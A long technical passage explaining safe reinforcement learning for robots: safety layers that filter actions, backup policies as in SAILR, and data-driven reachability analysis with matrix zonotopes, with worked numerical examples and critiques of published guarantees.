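Assuming that correcting a single step is enough causes more serious problems. In the formula, a zero action leaves the signal unchanged. This is right for the ball, whose action is its velocity, but not for the spaceship, which keeps drifting when its engines are off. The training data cannot fix this, because the drift is the same for every action and random pushes in opposite directions cancel out in the fit.

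In the wall example, the braking robot covers 20 centimeters per step, and its choice of acceleration changes that by at most half a centimeter either way. A linear layer learns this small change but not the 20 centimeters, so it starts to brake only when the robot has practically reached the distance limit.

The remaining distance, which Dalal and colleagues call *slack*, must be long enough for the robot to stop completely. For this robot, the limit is about 2.2 meters, as in the failsafe check. It does not depend on speed, so it still applies when the robot moves at 0.2 m/s and could stop within 2 centimeters. In an aisle 4 meters wide, no position would be far enough from both walls.

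Dalal and colleagues state that their method needs reasonable slack and actions with fairly short-term consequences. Their spaceship has inertia, but a small amount of slack can suffice if the spaceship moves slowly enough. The method cannot determine how much slack is needed, because that depends on the braking distance, which the one-step model does not contain.

### A signal that takes speed into account

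One remedy is to put the speed into the signal. Zhao, He and Liu (2021), in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, did this with the *implicit safe set algorithm*. For each obstacle, they define a *safety index*, which in the form used in their experiments is

$$\phi = \sigma + d_{\min} - d - k\,\dot d$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $d_{\min}$ the smallest permitted distance, $\sigma$ an extra margin, and $\dot d$ the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the robot approaches. The index must not be above zero. For a robot that drives straight at the obstacle at speed $v$, this means $d \ge d_{\min} + \sigma + kv$, so a faster robot has to stay farther away.

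The designer has to choose $k$ large enough that some available action always keeps the index from rising. For this form of the index, $k$ must be at least the top speed divided by the maximum deceleration, which is 2 seconds for the braking robot. The resulting index is safe but conservative. Leaving out the margins, the robot has to start slowing down 4 meters from the wall at 2 m/s, although it could stop in 2 meters. At 1 m/s, it has to start 2 meters away, although it could stop in 0.5 meters.

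The algorithm needs no linear model, because it tests actions on a simulator. If the proposed action would raise the index too much, the algorithm moves away from it in several random directions, with growing steps, until it finds safe actions. It then locates the boundary between safe and unsafe actions by repeated halving and picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. If it finds no safe actions, it searches the whole range of actions more systematically.

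Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the implicit safe set algorithm with the linear safety layer on eight Safety Gym tasks, with five seeds each. A simulated robot had to reach goals or push a box while avoiding one or four hazards or pillars. The linear layer's average cost over training was between 0.61 and 1.21 times that of unprotected PPO, and was higher than PPO's in five of the eight tasks. In every task it was also higher than the cost of PPO-Lagrangian and of constrained policy optimization. The implicit safe set algorithm had no violations in any task, and its returns were between 73% and 108% of unprotected PPO's.

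Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The linear prediction becomes inaccurate when the dynamics are strongly nonlinear, and a signal that contains only the distance may leave no safe action. They illustrate the second point with a randomly chosen unsafe state where no action reduced the distance-based index, while an index that included speed left a range of suitable actions.

The comparison was not on equal terms, though. The implicit safe set algorithm tested its candidate actions in the same simulator that ran the robot and then restored the earlier state, so its predictions were exact. The linear layer had only a model learned from random motion. On a physical robot, the algorithm would need a separate simulator or a learned model, and the proof does not cover errors in either.

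The proof also assumes noise-free motion, a robot that can produce every combination of acceleration and turning rate within its limits, and obstacles far enough apart that only one is critical at a time. The original version requires time steps close to zero. In a simple test with 0.01-second steps, a controller designed for continuous time let the index jump to a large positive value, so the 2024 version adds a margin for the length of the step. The search is also slow, taking 0.08 seconds per action for a simple wheeled robot and 0.46 seconds for a four-legged robot with 12 action dimensions without parallel computation.

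### Comparing an action with the backup policy

With a backup policy, the designer does not need to build a signal that includes speed. To judge an action, the layer estimates what would happen if the robot took it and the backup policy then controlled the rest of the run. If the backup policy brakes, the estimate covers the entire braking distance. Wagener and colleagues used this idea in the SAILR algorithm.

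Let $\mu$ be the backup policy and $\bar Q(s,a)$ the estimated probability of a failure if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\mu$. (The estimate is discounted, so later failures count for less.) The backup policy takes over when

$$\bar A(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

where $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is the estimate if $\mu$ chooses the current action too. The difference $\bar A$ is an advantage in the same sense as in constrained policy optimization, but for failures. Suppose braking now fails with probability 0.01, while one more step of driving followed by braking fails with probability 0.06. The advantage is 0.05, so with a threshold $\eta$ of 0.02 the robot brakes now.

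Other methods intervene whenever $\bar Q$ itself is too high. Wagener and colleagues object that this can be too conservative where the backup policy cannot prevent a failure. If a robot is too close to a small obstacle to brake but could still swerve, a backup policy that only brakes will hit it. No action there has a higher estimated failure probability than braking, so the advantage rule leaves control with the learner, which may steer around the obstacle.

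For the same reason, the backup policy only has to be safe from the robot's usual starting states, and it does not have to earn any reward. With $\eta = 0$ and exact estimates, no action the learner is allowed to take is more dangerous than the backup policy's choice. Wagener and colleagues show, by adding up these comparisons over a run, that the protected robot is at least as safe as one that follows the backup policy from the start.

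SAILR is also designed to produce a policy that is safe without the layer. It therefore trains the learner on a *surrogate problem*, in which every intervention ends the episode with a penalty for the intervention instead of for a crash. The real robot continues under the backup policy, but the learning algorithm receives only the motion up to the intervention, followed by the penalty. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve this problem.

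The safety half of the theorem limits the failure probability of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ after the engineer has removed the layer:

$$\bar V^{\hat\pi}(d_0) \le \bar Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\min(\sigma + \eta,\, 2\gamma)}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\bar V^{\hat\pi}(d_0)$ is the discounted failure probability from the usual starting states $d_0$, and $\bar Q(d_0,\mu)$ is the estimate for the backup policy from the same states. $\sigma$ is the amount by which $\bar Q$ may understate the danger over one step, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible return in the surrogate problem. The theorem assumes a penalty of 1. During training, with the layer in place, the same bound holds without $\varepsilon$. The theorem also limits the lost reward.

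The bound is useful only if all the error terms are very small. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction multiplies $\sigma + \eta$ by 100, so a threshold of 0.01 already allows a failure probability of 1. Some of the experiments used thresholds of 0.08 and 0.2, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. The last term is also hard to keep small, because $\varepsilon$ measures the gap from the optimum in units of return. If the reward is at most 1 per step, returns can reach 100, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is a ten-thousandth of that range. Training a neural network by trial and error does not guarantee a result that close to the optimum.

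### Removing the layer after training

Wagener and colleagues first tested SAILR on a simulated point robot with the same top speed, maximum acceleration and time step as the braking robot. The robot earned reward for quickly following a circle of radius 5, but it had to stay within 2.5 units of the center line, so it could not follow the full circle safely. The backup policy braked the robot to a stop.

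They obtained $\bar Q$ in three ways. One used neural networks trained on 10 million state-action pairs, each followed by a simulated braking run. The other two simulated the braking run before each action, one with the correct mass and one with half of it. All three versions had higher returns after training, safer final policies and fewer violations during training than constrained policy optimization and two Lagrangian methods, one of which also filtered actions with a learned critic.

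The version with half the mass is especially relevant because a robot with unknown dynamics will usually have a wrong model. A robot of half the mass would brake twice as hard, so the model predicts a stopping distance of 1 unit from top speed when the true distance is 2. To make the estimates more cautious, Wagener and colleagues counted a partial failure as soon as the robot came within 0.5 units of the boundary. This margin covers only half of the error when the robot heads straight for the boundary at top speed. It still led to far fewer violations, probably because a robot that follows a curve seldom approaches that way. Without the margin, the wrong model caused many violations in training, and both the return and the safety of the learned policy deteriorated.

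In the second experiment, a simulated two-legged runner called a half-cheetah earned reward for speed but had to keep one of its links at a height between 0.4 and 1. One version of SAILR used a planner that looked 16 steps ahead, again with either the correct mass or one that was too low. Another used a simple heuristic that intervened if the predicted height after the next step was outside the range from 0.4 to 0.9. All versions had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the methods with cost budgets, and earned about as much reward after training as constrained policy optimization.

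There were no violations during training with the heuristic, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe once the heuristic was removed. The policies trained with the planner stayed safe. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the heuristic rejected every action in some states. For instance, a link that is already rising fast may go above 0.9 on the next step whatever the motors do. The learner then cannot avoid the penalty, and it may have collected enough reward on the way there to outweigh it.

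Wagener and colleagues explain this with a small example. A learner can stay where it is for no reward, or move for a reward of 1 to a state where every action triggers an intervention. With the half-cheetah's penalty of 0.1, moving is worth $1 - 0.99 \times 0.1$, or about 0.9, so the best policy is to move. The intervention prevents the failure during training, but the same policy leads to it afterwards.

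The advantage rule excludes this case because the action with the lowest estimated failure probability never has a positive advantage, so at least one action is always permitted. In theory, any penalty above zero is then enough for the best policy to avoid interventions entirely. A follow-up experiment that varied the penalty supports this explanation. The heuristic produced safe policies only with relatively large penalties, while the planner needed only a penalty above zero. Larger penalties also lowered the return.

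The heuristic's perfect record in training is also partly due to the simulator, which ended the episode at each intervention. A physical robot that is about to fall cannot stop this way, so it needs a backup policy that can still prevent the fall. A rule that looks only one step ahead may trigger that policy too late.

### Layers that learn while the robot does

SAILR needs a backup policy and an estimate of its failures before training begins. ADVICE, the method Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) present in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, requires neither. The robot first explores without protection for about 500 to 1,000 episodes. ADVICE then labels an action unsafe if it led directly to a failure, and safe if it completed the task or was the first of an episode. A neural network learns from these examples to map similar ones close together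 and to separate safe from unsafe ones.

From then on, ADVICE compares each proposed action with its nearest neighbors on this map and accepts it if at least $K$ of them are safe. Otherwise it checks a grid of alternatives and picks the acceptable one with the highest expected return. The threshold $K$ rises with the number of recent violations, which makes the layer more cautious. Bethell and colleagues report about 50% fewer violations than with earlier methods.

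Halving the number of crashes is a real improvement for a method with so little prior knowledge, but it is far from guaranteeing safety. If no alternative passes the check, ADVICE carries out the original action. The labels also have the same weakness as a one-step check, because when the braking robot hits the wall, only its last action is labelled unsafe, although the decisive mistake happened up to two seconds earlier. ADVICE leaves the actions in between out of the training data.

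Recent methods aim to make the safety layer more reliable. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the probabilities of the possible next states and updates the layer as more data come in. In most test environments, it had about as many violations as an ideal "oracle" layer, although some updates temporarily reduced performance. A learner without a layer was generally less safe, even with a strong penalty for failures, because frequent rewards outweighed the occasional failures. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) adapts the layer to changes in the dynamics while the robot operates, which could help when the model uses the wrong mass.

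The backup policy can also be learned. *RECREG* (2026) trains one separately from the task policy and weights every failure equally, whereas a discounted cost budget gives later failures less weight. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alternates between training the safety layer and the policy, keeping one fixed while it trains the other.

These methods also need a rule for learning from steps where the layer replaced the proposed action. Recovery RL (2021) records the proposed action as if the robot had carried it out, which makes the layer part of the environment. *RECREG* rejects this solution and changes the task policy's learning rule to take safety into account. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* learns the dynamics from the corrected action, because that action moved the robot.

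Checking an action by simulation still works better than relying on a learned estimate. Oh and colleagues tested both on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A layer that simulated what would follow each action prevented all violations, and the return was at least as high as with constrained policy optimization or an unprotected learner. A layer that relied on a neural network's estimate allowed some violations, but far fewer than these two baselines.

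With a weak backup policy, a safety layer can keep a robot safe but be useless for its task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports an extreme case with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The backup controller could only balance the robot around a resting position, and its safety could be verified only in a small region. The layer intervened at all 1,000 steps, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot never fell and collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright.

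## Computing reachable sets from recorded motion

A simulated braking run shows only one possible outcome. To rule out a collision, a safety layer needs the whole reachable set or an *over-approximation*, a set that contains it and is usually larger. Engineers usually compute such sets from equations of motion. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to compute them from recorded motion, and *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2021) extended it. Selim and colleagues' safety layer uses this method.

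Many models of the same robot fit a noisy recording of its motion. Ordinary system identification picks the model that fits best, which may be wrong. Alanwar and colleagues instead keep every model that fits and compute the set of next states these models predict. If the noise stays within its assumed bounds, the true model is one of them, so the set contains the true next state.

### Zonotopes

The method needs a kind of set that a computer can move forward in time quickly. A zonotope consists of a center $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$, the *generators*:

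$$Z = \Bigl\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \beta_i\, g_i \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\Bigr\}$$

In the plane, one generator gives a line segment, two give a parallelogram, and a third in a new direction gives a hexagon.

Prediction mostly uses two operations on sets. A *linear map* multiplies every point of a set by a matrix $L$. For a zonotope, the program multiplies only the center and each generator by $L$. The *Minkowski sum* of two sets consists of every sum of a point from the first and a point from the second. For zonotopes, the program adds the two centers and joins the two lists of generators.

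Suppose the braking robot is 3 meters from the wall and moves at 2 m/s, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in each number. The center is $(3, 2)$ and the generators are $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$. In a 0.1-second step, the gap shrinks by 0.1 times the speed, so the linear map turns the second generator into $(-0.01, 0.1)$. Its first component is negative because a faster robot ends the step closer to the wall. With full braking, the center moves to $(2.805, 1.9)$, and noise of up to 1 centimeter adds the generator $(0.01, 0)$. The absolute values of the generators' first components add up to 0.12, so the gap is between 2.685 and 2.925 meters after the step.

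General polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces, can fit a set more closely but take much more computation. A drone's position, orientation and their rates of change make up 12 numbers. A box in 12 dimensions has 4,096 corners, and a program that stores the box by its corners has to move all of them. As a zonotope, the same box has only 12 generators. Storing a polytope by its faces makes the linear map quick to compute, but the work for a Minkowski sum can still double with every added dimension.

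A zonotope is always symmetric about its center, so it often has to be larger than the set it encloses. A *constrained zonotope* adds linear equations $A\beta = b$ that the factors $\beta_i$ must satisfy. Every bounded convex polytope can be written as a constrained zonotope, but even finding the width of a constrained zonotope in one direction requires solving an optimization problem.

A *matrix zonotope* is defined the same way, with matrices in place of vectors, as $C + \sum_i \beta_i G_i$. If each matrix is a possible rule of motion, a matrix zonotope is a set of models.

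### Every linear model that fits the recordings

In control engineering, $x$ stands for the state and $u$ for the action. Suppose first that the motion is linear:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown, but the noise $w_t$ lies in a known zonotope $Z_w$. The engineer records $T$ steps and puts the states before each step into the columns of a matrix $X_-$, the actions into $U_-$ and the states afterwards into $X_+$. The unknown noise values form a matrix $W$. Then

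$$X_+ = [A\;\,B]\,\Phi + W, \qquad \Phi = \begin{bmatrix} X_- \\ U_- \end{bmatrix}$$

If the recordings are varied enough, there is a matrix $H$ with $\Phi H = I$, a *right inverse* of $\Phi$. Multiplying both sides by $H$ gives $[A\;\,B] = (X_+ - W)H$. Nobody knows $W$, but it lies in a matrix zonotope $\mathcal{M}_w$, which has separate factors for the noise at every recorded step. Replacing the unknown noise with the whole set gives the set of models:

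$$\mathcal{M} = (X_+ - \mathcal{M}_w)\,H$$

The algorithm then applies all these models to all current states:

$$\hat R_{k+1} = \mathcal{M}\,(\hat R_k \times U_k) + Z_w$$

Here $\hat R_k \times U_k$ pairs every state in the current set with every action in $U_k$. If $\hat R_k$ contains all states the robot could be in now, $\hat R_{k+1}$ contains all states it could be in next, because the true matrices are in $\mathcal{M}$ and the true noise is in $Z_w$. The same argument then applies to the following step.

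A one-dimensional example shows the size of these sets. Let $x' = ax + w$ with $|w| \le 0.1$, and suppose the engineer has recorded two steps, one from 1 to 0.85 and one from 2 to 1.55. The usual right inverse of $\Phi = [1\;\,2]$ is the pseudoinverse, which has entries 0.2 and 0.4. The center of the model set is $0.2 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 1.55 = 0.79$. The noise can shift this by up to $0.1 \times (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.06$ either way, so $a$ lies between 0.73 and 0.85.

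Some of these values cannot be right. For example, 0.85 results from assuming that the noise was −0.1 in both recordings. But with that noise, the first recording gives $a = 0.95$ and the second gives $a = 0.825$, so no single model fits both. The first recording allows values from 0.75 to 0.95 and the second allows values from 0.725 to 0.825, so only values from 0.75 to 0.825 fit both.

In general, a noise matrix $W$ is possible only if some single model explains $X_+ - W$. This is the case when

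$$(X_+ - W)\,\Phi^\perp = 0$$

where the columns of $\Phi^\perp$ span all vectors that $\Phi$ maps to zero. In the example, this means $w_2 = 2w_1 - 0.15$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the noise in the two recordings. The condition is a linear equation for the noise factors, so adding it turns the model set into a *constrained matrix zonotope*, which describes exactly the models that fit the data.

Suppose the current state is between 1 and 1.2. With $a$ between 0.73 and 0.85 and new noise of up to 0.1, the next state is between 0.63 and 1.12. The exact model set narrows this to between 0.65 and 1.09. If the engineer knew that $a$ is 0.8, the range would be 0.70 to 1.06. Most of the width therefore comes from the noise and the uncertain starting state, and the rest from the unknown model.

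The zonotope calculation also widens the predicted range slightly. It writes the model as $0.79 + 0.06\beta$ and the state as $1.1 + 0.1\alpha$, so their product contains the term $0.006\,\alpha\beta$. A zonotope cannot represent the product $\alpha\beta$, so the program replaces it with a new, independent factor. This lowers the bottom of the range from 0.63 to 0.618. The multiplication is therefore an over-approximation, as Xie, Raimondo and colleagues (2026) treat it in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design*, although Alanwar and colleagues describe it as exact. The guarantee still holds because the set only becomes larger.

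Alanwar and colleagues tested the plain and constrained matrix zonotopes on a simulated linear system with five state variables, using 30 recorded steps. All computed sets contained the true reachable set, and the constrained version was tighter. But the constrained version took about 12.5 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 0.008 seconds for the plain version and 0.007 seconds for a calculation with the true equations. A robot that checks its plan ten times per second has only 0.1 seconds per check, so it can use the plain version but not the constrained one.

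They also compared the method with two alternatives. A standard identification method with an uncertainty range of two standard deviations gave much larger sets. The other technique fits a model so that its reachable sets contain all the recordings, but it does not guarantee that the sets contain future motion.

An engineer who knows something about the robot can add it as a further constraint. In the one-dimensional example, knowing that $a$ is at most 0.8 would narrow the range to between 0.75 and 0.8. In the five-variable test, Alanwar and colleagues added the constraint that certain variables barely affect each other, and the sets became smaller again. The calculation took 19.5 seconds.

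### Errors in the recordings themselves

The noise $w$ changes the robot's actual motion. A sensor can also report the wrong position, which is harder to handle. If the recorded state is $y = x + v$ with a measurement error $v$, the equation for the recordings becomes

$$Y_+ = A Y_- + B U_- + W + V_+ - A V_-$$

where the matrices $Y_+$ and $Y_-$ hold the recorded states, and $V_+$ and $V_-$ their errors. The last term contains the unknown matrix $A$, so a bound on the sensor error is not enough to bound the total error. The guaranteed version of the method assumes that the engineer knows a bound on $V_+ - AV_-$. In the experiment, Alanwar and colleagues calculated it from the true $A$, which would be unknown in practice. A rough limit on $A$ would also work. If sensor errors are at most 0.02 and $a$ is known to be between −1 and 1, the combined error is at most 0.04.

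They also propose a practical version that estimates this term from the largest deviations in the data. This version gave the tightest sets in the experiment, and they still contained the true set, but its guarantee requires the recordings to include the worst cases. Selim and colleagues leave out measurement noise, so their guarantee applies only when the recorded states are exact.

### Motion that is not linear

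Most robots have nonlinear dynamics. For example, a wheeled robot's next position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. No pair of matrices fits such motion exactly, so a model set that allows only for noise can miss the true next state.

Alanwar and colleagues therefore fit one linear model and then add enough uncertainty to cover its errors. Selim and colleagues use the same algorithm for their safety layer. The algorithm has four parts.

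1. **The extra set.** Before the first prediction, the algorithm builds a box $Z_\epsilon$ around zero. Its size depends on the Lipschitz constant $L$ and the covering radius $\delta$.

2. **The linear fit.** At each predicted step, the algorithm takes the centers $x^*$ and $u^*$ of the current state and action sets and fits a linear model by least squares:

$$M = (X_+ - c_w) \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ X_- - x^* \\ U_- - u^* \end{bmatrix}^{\dagger}$$

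Here $c_w$ is the center of the noise set, 1 is a row of ones, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse. The program subtracts $c_w$, $x^*$ and $u^*$ from every column.

3. **The residual bound.** For each recorded step, the algorithm subtracts the model's prediction from the state that actually followed. The smallest and largest differences in each dimension form a box. The algorithm enlarges this box by the noise set, because noise may have hidden part of the model's error, and calls the result $Z_L$.

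4. **The prediction.** The next set is the linear prediction plus all three sources of uncertainty:

$$\hat R_{k+1} = M\bigl(1 \times (\hat R_k - x^*) \times (U_k - u^*)\bigr) + Z_w + Z_L + Z_\epsilon$$

Suppose drag slows a coasting robot from speed $v$ to $v - 0.1v^2$ in each step, without noise. Recorded steps that start at 0, 1 and 2 m/s end at 0, 0.9 and 1.6 m/s. The least-squares line for the next speed is $0.833 + 0.8(v - 1)$, and the recorded speeds differ from it by −0.033 to +0.067 m/s. If the current speed is between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s, adding this error range to the line gives a next speed between 0.72 and 0.98 m/s, which contains the true range of 0.819 to 0.979 m/s.

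The fit weights every recording equally, so it is not really local. Centering it on a state other than the current one would give the same line, written differently. More recordings between 0 and 2 m/s would not help much, because the true curve bends away from any straight line over that range and the residual box would stay about 0.1 m/s wide. With recordings only from 0.8 to 1.2 m/s, the box would shrink to about 0.004 m/s.

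### The Lipschitz constant and the covering radius

The residual box covers the model's errors at the recorded points, but the robot will usually be somewhere in between. To limit what can happen there, the method assumes that the dynamics do not change too sharply. For any two pairs $z$ and $z'$ of a state and an action,

$$\lVert f(z) - f(z') \rVert \le L\,\lVert z - z' \rVert$$

The covering radius $\delta$ is the greatest distance from any state-action pair that could occur to the nearest recorded pair. The outcome of an unrecorded pair therefore differs from that of the nearest recorded pair by at most $L\delta$.

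In the drag example, every speed between 0 and 2 m/s is within 0.5 m/s of a recorded one, so $\delta$ is 0.5. Since $L$ is 1, the extra set is ±0.5 m/s, which widens the predicted range from 0.72–0.98 to 0.22–1.48 m/s. Recordings at intervals of 0.1 m/s would reduce $\delta$ to 0.05 and the extra set to ±0.05 m/s. With little data, the extra set can be much larger than the error it is meant to cover. The algorithm adds it at every step, so it builds up like the noise in the braking example.

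The published versions differ in the size of the extra set. In 2020, Alanwar and colleagues used $\pm L\delta$. The 2021 version and the one by Selim and colleagues use $\pm L\delta/2$, although the proof still allows a difference of $L\delta$ in either direction. The halved set can be too small. For example, if $f(x) = \tfrac{2}{\pi}\sin(\pi x/2)$ is recorded without noise only at $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, where $f$ is zero, then $L$ and $\delta$ are both 1. The fitted line is zero everywhere and has no residuals, so with the halved set the predicted next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but from $x = 1$ the system moves to 0.64.

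Even the full $L\delta$ can be too small. The proof compares the true motion with the linear prediction at the nearest recording, while the algorithm uses the prediction at the current state. If that recording lies outside the current set, the two predictions can also differ, for instance when the fitted line keeps rising beyond the last recording while the true curve turns down. Adding the steepness of the fitted model to $L$ accounts for this difference but makes the sets larger.

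Without equations, someone also has to find $L$ and $\delta$. If the recordings are spread evenly, Alanwar and colleagues suggest these estimates:

$$\hat L = \max_{i \ne j} \frac{\lVert f(z_i) - f(z_j) \rVert}{\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert}, \qquad \hat\delta = \max_i \min_{j \ne i} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

$\hat L$ is the steepest change between any two recordings, and $\hat\delta$ is the largest distance from a recording to its nearest neighbor. In the drag example, $\hat L$ is 0.9, slightly below the true value of 1, and $\hat\delta$ is 1, twice the true covering radius. Selim and colleagues estimate them from 500 recorded steps per robot, a number they chose by experiment rather than by proof.

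Both numbers have to hold everywhere the robot might go during the prediction. Nobody knows this region before computing the reachable sets, but any larger region that contains it will do. If better values are available for the part of the region that matters at a given step, the algorithm can use them to produce smaller sets.

### Separate constants for each dimension

A single $L$ must be large enough for the component of the state that changes most sharply. Suppose one component can change by 20 per unit of distance and another by 0.5, with $\delta = 0.02$. Using 20 for both adds a set of ±0.4 in each dimension, but with separate constants the second dimension needs only ±0.01. If that dimension is the robot's distance from a wall in meters, the difference is 39 centimeters of clearance.

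Selim and colleagues found that using the same Lipschitz constant $L$ and covering radius $\delta$ for all dimensions made the reachable sets too large, because a robot's state variables usually have different scales. They therefore estimate both separately for each dimension. Separate Lipschitz constants are safe because each one limits the change in one component of the next state, but separate covering radii are harder to justify. A robot's next position can also depend on its heading and speed, so a recording with almost the same position may not have a similar outcome.

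### The tank and the vehicle

Alanwar and colleagues tested the nonlinear algorithm on a simulated continuous stirred tank reactor, a standard example from chemical engineering. The simulation has two state variables and two inputs. They applied three of their algorithms as if they did not know what kind of system had produced the data.

The set computed by the linear method did not contain the reference set, which was computed from the equations. The noise bound was only 0.000005, so the set of linear models was far too small to account for the curvature of the true dynamics. A version that fits polynomials came closer. The sets from the Lipschitz algorithm contained the reference set but were the largest of the three. Reachable sets of nonlinear systems can usually only be over-approximated, even from the equations, so the comparison does not show exactly how much of the extra size was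 unnecessary.

The 2020 test on the same type of reactor left out $Z_\epsilon$, and the computed sets still contained the reference set. Alanwar and colleagues note that this worked in their examples because they had enough data, but that the guarantee needs $Z_\epsilon$. The result is therefore weak evidence that leaving it out would work for a robot with fewer recordings.

The hardware test used SVEA, a small research car. A motion capture system measured its position, and the inputs were steering angle and velocity. The recordings came from earlier drives of the same car in other situations. With an assumed noise bound of 0.05, the predicted sets contained the car's actual path.

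This shows that the method can work with real measurements, but each set covered only a single step. A safety layer has to predict a complete braking maneuver, which takes six steps for Selim and colleagues' Turtlebot, and errors grow with every step. Comparing a set with a driven path also checks only the outcomes that happened, so the set could still miss other possible outcomes.

### Smaller sets from the same amount of data

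Xie and colleagues reduced the size of the model set for linear systems in two ways. The first is to choose a better right inverse. In the one-dimensional example, any two numbers with $h_1 + 2h_2 = 1$ form a right inverse, and the uncertainty about $a$ is $0.1 \times (|h_1| + |h_2|)$. The pseudoinverse, $(0.2, 0.4)$, gives an uncertainty of 0.06. The best choice, $(0, 0.5)$, gives 0.05, so $a$ lies between 0.725 and 0.825. It uses only the recording from state 2, where the same noise causes half as much error in the estimate of $a$ as it does in state 1. For larger systems, a standard optimization program finds the right inverse $H$ with the smallest sum of row lengths.

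The second improvement is to have the algorithm collect data by choosing the action expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty the most. In the example, a single recording from state 10 would determine $a$ to within 0.01.

On a five-variable system with 60 recorded steps, the original method produced a final set with 64 times the volume of the one computed from the true equations. Designed inputs reduced this to 42 times, and adding the better right inverse reduced it to 17 times. In five dimensions, a set with 64 times the volume corresponds to one about 2.3 times as wide in each direction, and a set with 17 times the volume to one about 1.8 times as wide. The improvement in clearance is therefore smaller than the reduction in volume.

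Xie and colleagues also state that the new reachable set lies inside the old one, but this does not follow from its smaller size. In the one-dimensional example, the new range for $a$ starts at 0.725 and the old one at 0.73, so the new range, though shorter, is not inside the old one. Both ranges are still safe, and a method could use their overlap.

Designed inputs could have drawbacks as well as benefits for nonlinear robots. The most informative recordings for a linear model tend to be far from the center of the data, where a nonlinear robot's motion differs most from a linear fit. Large inputs also require plenty of free space. Selim and colleagues recorded their data in an empty environment, with random actions.

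Other recent papers address different reasons that reachable sets are large or slow to compute. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Perturbation Theory* (2026) also reports that constrained matrix zonotopes give tighter sets but require significantly more computation, and analyzes how differences between the possible models enlarge the predicted set. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) allows nonconvex sets. *Transformer-Accelerated Interpolated Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2026) uses a neural network to speed up the calculation.

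### Updating the models while the robot moves

All these versions assume that the robot still moves as it did during the recordings. If it picks up a heavy load, the old recordings no longer describe how it moves. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar, 2025) instead updates the model set after every new measurement.

The algorithm starts with a set of models large enough to contain the true one. After each step, it compares the measured state with the prediction of the set's central model and moves the center to reduce the error:

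$$C_{k+1} = C_k + K_k\,(y_k - \varphi_k C_k)$$

Here $\varphi_k$ contains the state and action before the step, $y_k$ is the state afterwards, and the gain $K_k$ sets the weight of the new measurement. The algorithm also shrinks the generators in the directions that the measurement gives information about, and adds new generators for the noise.

Finally, it enlarges the old generators by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where the *forgetting factor* $\lambda$ is slightly below 1. With $\lambda = 0.96$, they grow by about 2% per update. The enlargement leaves room for changes in the robot's dynamics, and old measurements gradually lose their influence. A smaller $\lambda$ covers faster changes but makes the sets larger, and if $\lambda$ is too small, the estimate can diverge.

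For nonlinear systems, the algorithm calculates the residual bound from a short window of recent steps, which makes the fit local, as the narrower range of speeds did in the drag example. On the stirred tank, Naderi and colleagues used a window of five steps and predicted four steps ahead. Their sets were tighter than those of the 2021 method, which used 35 trajectories recorded in advance.

Both methods were then tested on a JetRacer, a small racing car, with predictions three steps ahead. Without a load, both methods' sets contained the car's motion, and the updated sets were smaller. With a 2-kilogram payload, the sets from the old recordings no longer contained the car's motion, but the updated sets did. The older method failed in the same way in a simulated linear system whose matrices changed slightly at every step.

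The payload test is especially relevant to Selim and colleagues' safety layer, which uses the older method and does not update its reachability data during operation. Their proof holds only while the recordings represent the robot's current dynamics.

Naderi and colleagues point out that early in updating, when there are few measurements, the guarantee for nonlinear systems does not yet hold. The first sets on the JetRacer were also large because the algorithm had little data about the car. A robot that must not collide in its first episode therefore still needs earlier recordings or a safe place to collect new ones.

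## Correcting an unsafe plan before the robot executes it

When the reachable sets of a plan overlap an obstacle, the safety layer has to find a different plan before the robot's next action is due. Selim and colleagues' Black-box Reachability-based Safety Layer (BRSL) has 0.1 seconds to check and correct each plan on both their Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, and their quadrotor, a drone with four rotors.

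### One planning cycle

At the start of each cycle, the robot already has a plan that passed the check. In the first cycle, this plan is to stay stopped. In later cycles, it is the rest of the last safe plan.

BRSL first extends the policy's next action into a plan of several steps. The policy picks one action at a time from the robot's state and sensor readings, so planning further ahead requires predicting them. The predictions come from an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that all learn to predict the same thing. Each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state and readings, and the program draws a sample from it. The policy then picks an action based on the prediction, and the ensemble predicts the result. This repeats for eight steps on the Turtlebot and 11 on the quadrotor.

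The layer then uses recorded motion to compute a reachable set for each step and checks every set against every obstacle. If no set overlaps an obstacle and the plan ends in a stop, the robot carries out the first action. Otherwise the layer adjusts the actions. If it finds no safe plan in time, the robot continues the previous safe plan.

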